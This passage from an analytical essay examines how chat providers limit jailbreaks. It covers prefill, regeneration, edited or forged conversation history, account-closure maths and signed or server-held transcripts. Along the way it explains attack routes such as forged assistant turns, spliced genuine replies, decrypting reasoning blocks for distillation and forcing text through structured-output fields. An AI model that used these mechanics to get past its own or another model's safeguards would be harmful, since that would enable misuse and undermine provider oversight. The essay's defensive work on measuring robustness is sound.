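Telling people when a filter has blocked them is fair to honest users, but it also shows attackers which attempts failed. Anthropic initially hid another Fable 5 filter, which covers the development of advanced AI models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them. It called hiding the filter the wrong tradeoff and apologised. A robustness test should assume that attackers know when a filter has blocked them.

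### Did anyone jailbreak Fable 5?

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but that the separate filters were still working. It added that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only public information, and that a wider review of usage had found no dangerous content getting through.

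The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. By Anthropic's own description, Pliny jailbroke the model in the usual sense. Screenshots can't show whether Pliny also got past the whole system. To determine that, someone would have to establish which model wrote each answer, whether the filters were supposed to cover the subject, and whether the answer would help an attacker. Anthropic has the records to check this, but it is also defending its own product, so an outside expert's review of them would be more convincing. The UK institute's results are better evidence than either side's claims, and they show that skilled testers could get some cyberattack answers past both the model and the filters, but not reliable help with a whole attack.

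A second report had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the work was routine defence and that several weaker models could do it too. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding.

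If the filter misses a random 1% of cases, a user who redraws 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, the missed 1% does little harm, but a tester should check the quality of those answers.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists a similar combination of measures: trained refusals, filters around the model, later analysis of usage, and action against people who misuse the model. Since GPT-5.6, the filters have included classifiers that use the model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a fast first stage picked out sensitive subjects such as biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts.

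GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the earlier Sol, according to OpenAI figures cited in the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). If 91.5% is the model's refusal rate without filters, and every other attempt produced a forbidden answer, the filters would have to catch all but about one in 8,500 of those answers for only 1 attempt in 100,000 to succeed. OpenAI also warned of false alarms on legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

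### The race between success and detection

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether this works depends on whether the provider decides to close the account before the user first succeeds.

Say that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads the provider to close the account with probability d. The user succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), they fail but keep the account, which puts them back where they started. The chance S that they succeed before losing the account is therefore

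S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and d is 1 in 100, S is about 1%. A user who could keep trying forever would eventually succeed, so closing accounts makes a big difference. But a user with 100 fresh accounts gets 100 such chances, and at least one of them succeeds 63% of the time. These are the results for other values, with p still at 1 in 10,000:

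| Chance of closure per failed attempt | One account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 61% | 99.99% |

An account lasts about 1/d attempts on average, so someone with A accounts has an attempt budget of roughly A/d. For a tolerated risk of q, the target becomes

p ≤ q × d / A

A provider can tolerate a failure rate ten times higher if it either detects attackers ten times sooner or makes it ten times harder to open new accounts. If its filter has already blocked the obvious failures, p is the combined failure rate of the model and the filter.

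The formula assumes that the provider closes the account before the next attempt. If staff review flagged accounts the next morning, a program may already have drawn 10,000 samples, with a 63% chance of at least one success, however accurate the review is. A usage limit of 100 samples an hour would allow only 1,000 in a ten-hour night before the review, which reduces the chance to 9.5%.

Providers often set usage limits to manage cost and demand, and they may let users pay to exceed them. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, after which they needed usage credits. A limit that users can pay to exceed slows an attacker only by putting a price on further attempts.

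Closing an account can't take back an answer the user already has. A user who wants a recipe needs only one successful attempt, so closing the account has to happen before then to stop them from getting it. But when a hacking campaign takes an agent several days, closing the account on the second day may still prevent most of the damage.

A provider can measure d by opening test accounts, making the same attempts it used to measure p, and counting how many fail before its staff or software closes each account. The staff shouldn't know which accounts are tests. If 50 accounts last 100 attempts on average, d is about 1 in 100 for that kind of request. For requests that look more innocent, d may be much lower.

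### Telling an attack from redrafting

To detect repeated sampling, a provider has to link requests that look separate. A filter that checks only the current conversation can't detect a refusal that the user deleted, or 500 earlier samples from the same point. The provider needs a per-account record that persists across edits, new chats and, with a stateless API, separate requests. For Fable 5 and other models of its class, Anthropic requires all traffic, including from business customers, to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It doesn't train new models on this data and deletes nearly all of it afterwards.

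Such records can show several signs of an attack:

- many draws from an unchanged conversation, especially just after refusals or blocks
- repeated returns to the same message, each time with a small change
- requests that arrive faster or for longer than a person could send them
- nearly identical forbidden requests from accounts that share a payment card or a device
- harmless-looking requests that add up to a forbidden task

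A novelist who can't get a murder scene right produces the first two signs, and a programmer who runs one prompt 1,000 times to test a product produces the third. People whose harmless requests are refused may also reword them and try again, so each false alarm from a filter can make an honest customer look more like an attacker. The content of a user's requests is better evidence than their frequency, and the strongest evidence is probably a combination of the two, when a user keeps regenerating responses to requests that the model should refuse.

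When attackers are rare, even a good signal flags mostly honest users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a signal flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 110 honest users for each attacker. A provider that closed accounts automatically on that signal would do far more harm to honest users than to attackers. It could reasonably use the signal to decide which accounts a person should review.

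Waiting for several flags before closing an account protects honest users, but less than it would if false flags were random, because they cluster among certain users. If a million honest users each sent 100 requests a month and a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests at random, closing accounts at the first flag would remove about 49,000 users a month, and waiting for the third would remove about 20. But a security engineer or virologist doing legitimate work might have 5% of their requests flagged and reach the third flag within the month.

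## Choosing which features to restrict, and for whom

If a product misses its target with a feature switched on, the provider can improve the model and its filters, or it can switch the feature off. Switching it off is quicker, but honest users lose it too, and attackers may find another way to do the same thing. Four questions help with the decision:

1. How much does the feature raise a determined user's chance of success?
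2. Can that user get the same effect another way?
3. What do honest users lose without it?
4. Can the provider enforce the limit?

| Feature | Effect on the chance of success | Other ways to get the effect | What honest users lose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | More attempts at the same p | Resend the prompt in a new chat | A quick second try at a dull or wrong answer | Easy to hide the button, harder to cap attempts across accounts |
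| Editing one's own messages | Removes refusals and saves progress through a multi-step request | Start again and repeat the steps, which is slower | A way to fix mistakes without starting over | Possible in an app, very hard over a stateless API |
| Editing the model's messages | Can raise p a great deal | Paste an invented conversation into a message, which usually works less well | Sample answers, trimmed histories, corrected drafts | Possible if the provider stores or signs the history |
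| Prefill | Can raise p by a factor of thousands | Tell the model how to begin, which it can ignore | Fixed formats, continued drafts, consistent characters | Easy on a provider's own API |

A provider has to judge a restriction by the most effective route it leaves open to the user, because that route can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose the worst prefill makes a model fail half the time, and the worst invented assistant message makes it fail a tenth of the time. Removing prefill alone cuts the user's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from 99.9% to 65%, which is still far above a 1% tolerance.

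### Does removing the regenerate button help?

One argument for keeping the regenerate button is that removing it achieves little when a request fits in one message. Users can paste the same prompt into a new chat, and p doesn't change because the model receives the same text. Removing the button makes no difference to someone with a script, but a person copying and pasting by hand might take 40 seconds per attempt instead of 30, which gives 90 samples an hour instead of 120. If p is 1 in 1,000, a person who keeps this up for four hours has a 30% chance of success without the button and 38% with it.

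Many people already resend prompts by hand. In a survey for *Mutable Transcripts*, 12 of 17 people said they copy an earlier prompt, change it and send it again, and only six said they edit the original message. Most of the 17 were researchers or developers, so the habit may be less common among other users.

The argument is weaker for a request that takes several steps. Without a regenerate button, a user who wants another try at the fourth reply has to leave the refusal in the conversation or rebuild the first three exchanges in a new chat. In the earlier four-step example, a user who could return to the last accepted step needed 20 messages on average. If leaving a refusal in place cuts the chance of acceptance from 20% to 2%, a user who can't go back needs about 120, even with the best mix of continuing and starting over. That sixfold gain disappears if the product still lets users edit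 their messages, because they can change a comma and send the message again. Removing only the regenerate button therefore does almost nothing to stop determined misuse, and it annoys honest users.

A cap on the number of samples is better, because it also counts resent prompts and edited ones.

### How Claude lost prefill

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first Claude model on general release to reject prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Later models also reject it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the reason that newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. This explains why customers can manage without prefill, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed a working feature.

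Neither document gives a security reason, and neither does the discussion of prefill in the Opus 4.6 system card. But Anthropic was aware of the effect on misuse. In the audit for that card, it told the scoring model that bad behaviour after such a prefill was no longer an opportunity for real-world misuse, because customers couldn't use that kind of prefill. The change may also have been partly technical, since prefill never worked with extended thinking and Opus 4.6 introduced a mode in which the model decides when to think.

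Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common use:

| Use of prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or another format | Structured outputs, which make the answer follow a format the customer defines |
| Picking one label from a list | Structured outputs, or a tool with a list of permitted labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, plus software that deletes any introduction that still appears |
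| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks the model to go on |
| Reminding the model of something in a long chat | The same reminder in a user message |

Honest customers who used prefill to get past refusals used it the same way attackers do. They lose nothing from a restriction on prefill if newer models refuse fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic says they do.

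Structured outputs could reintroduce some of the risk of prefilling. If a customer can define a field with only one permitted value, the model has to write the customer's words there, much as if the customer had prefilled them. Testers should try this on any product that accepts such formats, placing the field before the part of the answer that the model writes freely.

Whether prefill is restricted also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's current models, predates the restriction and still accepts prefill. If an older model can cause a given harm, removing prefill from a newer one doesn't prevent that harm.

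### What broke

Developers had little time to adapt. A couple of weeks after the change, ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no deprecation period, the usual warning before a feature is removed. ProAndMax's workaround turns the prefill into an instruction about how to start the reply. The model still generates every word of the reply, so it can refuse, but a tester should measure p with instructions like this because they are the obvious substitute for prefills.

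In April, Agno fixed a related problem in its software for building agents. Conversations that ended with an assistant message had been causing silent failures or malformed requests, so the software now adds a user message at the end. This turns an attempted prefill into a complete earlier reply, a weaker kind of invented text that Claude still accepts. In June, a user wrote in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that 70% or more of requests from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, were failing with an error message that the model didn't support prefill.

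Anthropic's ban on prefill brings Claude closer to the industry norm. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) couldn't test closed models in *In-Place Feedback* because most commercial providers offered no way to continue an unfinished text. Providers restrict complete messages less. OpenAI and Google let developers write the model's earlier replies by hand, and Anthropic's ban covers only the last message in a request. None of the three requires customers to keep the conversation on its servers.

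### Preserved thinking

Anthropic next restricted history editing. When a recent Claude model reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted thinking block. The customer sends the block back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. Since 31 August 2026, new accounts using certain models have been unable to send a block back after changing the text before it.

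The stated aim is to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers, a user could edit the conversation before a block of encrypted reasoning and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. Some distillers do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic adds that a model trained this way can gain the abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

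Anthropic's technical guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains what the API checks. Each block is tied to everything that came before it: the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If any of these has changed, the request fails. Each block is also tied to the model that produced it, and only some other models can read it. On four of the newest models, a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If the model can't read the block or the account can't use it, the API removes the block and answers without it.

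How strictly the check applies depends on the model and the age of the account:

| Models | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked by default |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked |

Anthropic restricted new accounts first because that is where it sees the most distillation abuse. Account age is a crude way to decide whom to trust. Restricting by age spared established customers for a while, but it didn't affect attackers who already had an old account or could buy one.

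There are several exceptions. Customers can have the affected blocks removed, and the edited request then goes through. They can also change tools and instructions partway through a conversation by adding to it instead of rewriting it. For long conversations, the API can write a signed summary that replaces the older messages. Anthropic's own apps handle all this for their users.

Because of these exceptions, the check doesn't stop most jailbreaks that use edited history. It protects the model's reasoning blocks, which a conversation doesn't have to contain. An attacker who invents a whole conversation has no blocks to send, and one who edits a real conversation can have the blocks removed. Anthropic also lets customers add a turn from another company's model at the end without invalidating Claude's earlier blocks. An attacker could presumably put an invented assistant message there, as in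 the Context Compliance Attack.

The check doesn't limit regenerating either, because that leaves the conversation unchanged. A user can also go back to an earlier turn and delete everything after it, because the text before the remaining blocks stays the same. A tester should therefore keep every history-editing test for these models and run the edited conversations with the blocks removed, since a model may refuse more or less often without its earlier reasoning.

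Enforcement can also vary by provider. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, warned developers using Fable 5.1 not to rely on edits succeeding, because some providers already enforced the check and others could start.

### Signed and server-held history

Microsoft had proposed two more general defences in March 2025, when it published the Context Compliance Attack. A provider could sign conversation histories with a secret key, or keep some of the conversation on its own servers.

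To sign a history, the provider feeds the conversation and its secret key into a function that produces a short code:

t = F(K, m₁, m₂, …, mₖ)

Here K is the key and m₁ to mₖ are the messages so far. The customer returns the code t with the next request, and the provider recomputes it from the messages it receives. If anyone has changed a word, the codes won't match. Without the key, the customer can only guess the code for an edited conversation, and a guess at a 128-bit code has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right.

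The code has to cover the whole conversation. If the provider signed each reply separately, an attacker could collect genuine replies from different chats and splice them together. They could put a "Yes, I can help with that" about a cake recipe after a question about poison. Preserved thinking already prevents this for the text before a thinking block. A strict signing scheme would differ mainly in rejecting any assistant message without a valid code, whereas Anthropic accepts conversations with no thinking blocks.

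A strict scheme would take a lot away from honest developers, who couldn't write sample answers for the model to imitate, bring in a chat from another company's model, or shorten a long history themselves. Anthropic's signed summaries show how a provider can make shortening histories possible again. They should also make it harder to insert a false approval into an agent's record of its work. For the other uses, the provider could accept unsigned replies but show them to the model as quotations in the user's message. Developers could still supply examples, but an attacker would have only something close to a pasted conversation, which usually works less well than separate turns.

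With server-held history, the customer sends only the new message and the provider supplies the rest of the conversation. The provider also keeps a record of abandoned branches, which it needs to count attempts. Signatures can't provide that record, because a valid signature shows only that one branch is genuine. The drawbacks of server-held history are the storage it requires and the loss of privacy, though Anthropic already requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2.

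Anthropic's server-held conversations, introduced in November 2026, are designed for speed. They expire five minutes after the last request, so they suit a working agent but not someone who returns to a chat the next day. Because they are optional, an attacker can still send the history by hand, so stored history improves security only when the product refuses history sent any other way.

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's API can do this without waiting for the provider, by keeping each conversation on its own server and accepting only new messages from visitors. The website plugins that let visitors forge the chatbot's replies lacked this protection. Honest visitors would hardly notice the change.

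### What editing is worth to honest users

If a model's draft has a mistake in the middle, the user normally describes the mistake and gets a whole new draft, which may contain new errors. Choi and colleagues tested an alternative in which the user corrects the mistake in the model's answer, deletes whatever depended on it, and has the model continue from there. A product can offer this only if it supports both prefill and editing of the model's messages.

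They tried it on five sets of problems with five open-weight models. Another model played the user. It knew the right answers and pointed out the earliest serious error without giving away the solution. On two of the sets, the researchers also tested a compromise, in which the corrected draft went to the model inside an ordinary user message. These are the shares of problems solved after nine rounds of feedback:

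| Problems and model | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Corrected draft in a user message | Corrected draft that the model continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Science, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |

The compromise matters because it requires neither risky feature. On the science questions, it captured nearly all of the extra benefit for Gemma and about two thirds for Qwen. On mathematics it captured much less, but there was also less to gain. These are small models, and larger ones may follow ordinary feedback better, so users of a current product could lose less by doing without prefill. On the other hand, the simulated user often edited badly, with only 40.6% of its edits to Gemma's mathematics answers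 being appropriate, and a real expert would probably do better.

Choi and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written research papers to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated direct editing above ordinary feedback on all five questions, and the largest difference was in how tired they felt. They gave the highest ratings to a version that allowed both. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use these edits to get around a model's safety training, and suggest running each edit through a safety filter before the model continues. The filter would have to read the edit together with the request, because a few agreeable words look harmless on their own.

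*Mutable Transcripts* took a gentler approach, in which the user asks for a change in plain language and a model rewrites both sides of the conversation. For example, someone who asked about Ireland's economy but meant Iceland can have every earlier message corrected. The 17 participants preferred this to ordinary chat on all five measures, and 15 said they would use it. In three sample conversations, it cut the average number of turns from eight to four. By the end of the ordinary versions, an average of 71% of the text was out of date.

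However, the study's ordinary chat allowed only follow-up corrections, so participants didn't compare the new feature with editing their own earlier message and getting new replies, which would also have replaced Ireland with Iceland. The study is therefore good evidence that people want to correct a conversation, but weak evidence that they need to change the model's words to do it.

Letting a model make the edits gives the provider a chance to refuse some of them. The provider then has to test the editing model too, because a user could ask it to rewrite the history so that the assistant had already agreed to a forbidden request.

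### Access for researchers and other vetted users

Safety researchers have a stronger claim to prefill than most customers. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests of alignment and jailbreaks often rely on it. When Anthropic withdrew prefill from customers, it kept the feature available to its own automated investigator because prefill can help draw out a model's descriptions of itself. Outside researchers using the ordinary API can't run tests that need prefill on Claude 4.6 or later models, so buyers of those models have to rely on measurements by Anthropic or by testers to whom it gives special access.

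Anthropic has a programme that lets researchers request continued access to retired models, some of which accepted prefill. Those models are useful for checking old results, but researchers can learn little from them about whether a new model recovers from a bad opening.

Vetting keeps dangerous users away from the feature but does not change p. Suppose one prefill customer in 10,000 wants a forbidden answer. If a million customers have prefill, the provider should expect about 100 of them to want one. If only 500 research teams have it, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them does. A careful identity check should reduce that chance further, although attackers have more reason than anyone to apply. An attacker who gets access will almost certainly succeed, so the provider should judge this kind of access by the expected number of successes instead of the risk per determined user.

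Someone could also steal a vetted customer's API key. Since November 2026, organisations have been able to limit the network addresses from which Anthropic's API accepts their requests, and it seems reasonable to require such a limit for access to prefill. Companies that resell access can now tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so Anthropic can restrict one customer without cutting off the others.

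Vetted access doesn't have to relax every restriction. Mythos 5.2 is available only to verified organisations, and its content safeguards are looser than Fable's, but it still rejects prefill and its thinking blocks still go through the usual check. This makes sense if Anthropic is worried about distillation, because a security company can need help with exploits without needing to edit the model's history.

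Companion apps used by children call for more restriction. An adult who keeps regenerating until the model is rude has got what they wanted, but a rule against sexual content is meant to protect the child using the app, and a 13-year-old who keeps regenerating until a character turns sexual has still been harmed. Role-play also gives users an innocent reason to rewrite a character's lines, and a child who can edit a reply and have the character continue from it has much of the control that prefill gives. The app can keep the character consistent by supplying the opening of a reply from its own server, and it can let children edit only their own messages. It would need a reliable way to identify children, or it would have to apply the same limits to everyone.

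### Why open-weight developers can't restrict these features

None of these limits works when people run the model on their own computers, because they control the whole conversation and how many responses they sample.

Microsoft suggested that a redesigned open model could take cryptographic signatures as part of its input. If the secret signing key is on the user's computer, the user can sign a forged history. If only the developer has the key, every reply has to go to the developer for a signature, which defeats the purpose of running the model at home. The user could also retrain the model to ignore missing signatures.

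An open model's weights must meet the target on their own, with the worst prefill and no filter. An attacker with a rented computer might draw a million samples, so keeping the chance of even one harmful answer below 1% would require p, the chance per sample, to be below 1 in 100 million. The open models of early 2026 fell far short of this when testers prefilled their answers, and users can also edit the parameters to remove refusals.

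For severe harms, a developer can't expect refusal training to meet such a target. It has to either show that the model can't help even when it complies, or withhold the weights. For milder harms, it can accept a much higher q. A company that hosts an open model can still restrict features to protect its own customers, for example by stopping visitors from making a shop's chatbot post malicious links. But these restrictions won't keep a recipe from someone who can download the same model.

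### Deciding for a product with a 1% tolerance

Suppose a chat app's provider accepts a 1% chance, q, that a determined user gets a convincing scam message within 1,000 attempts. For each feature, testers have created the worst context they could and measured p, the chance per attempt that such a message gets past both the model and the filter. The provider can then allow q/p attempts. The failure rates in this example are invented.

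| Feature | Failure rate in the worst context found | Attempts allowed at 1% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 | Keep |
| Editing one's own messages | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | Keep, and count every branch |
| Editing the model's messages | 1 in 500 | 5 | Remove |
| Prefill | 1 in 50 | Less than one | Remove, and offer fixed formats |

The provider should keep the regenerate feature because it meets the target and users could imitate it anyway. It should cap attempts at 1,000, the lower of the two figures for the features it keeps, and count resent and edited prompts towards the same total. If one person could plausibly open ten accounts, the cap should be 100 per account. The cap should apply only to requests that the model ought to refuse, so that someone rewriting a wedding speech can regenerate it as often as they like.

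Letting users edit their own messages only just meets the target, but the feature is worth keeping because people constantly use it to correct mistakes. The provider has to measure the rate over whole campaigns in which simulated users return to earlier turns. If a new model fails that test, the provider could stop people from returning to a turn after repeated refusals of the same forbidden request, and leave editing unrestricted otherwise.

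No practical cap on attempts makes it acceptable to let users edit the model's messages, since five attempts would take about two minutes. The app can instead store the conversation on its server and accept only user messages. Users can still correct a draft if the app sends their corrected version as a user message. Testers then have to test these messages too, because an invented draft in one may also raise p.

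With prefill, the model misses the robustness target on the first attempt. A chat app loses little without prefill, and the provider can instead offer structured outputs or a few fixed openings after testing each one.

If the provider also sells an API, business customers will want to write sample replies for the model. They could still do most of this if the provider signed the replies the model actually wrote and presented the rest as quotations. If testers find that quoted replies still produce a failure once in 5,000 samples, the tolerance allows 50 attempts. The provider could then limit hand-written replies to customers whose identity it has checked, or improve the filter until it blocks 19 of every 20 scam messages that now get through.
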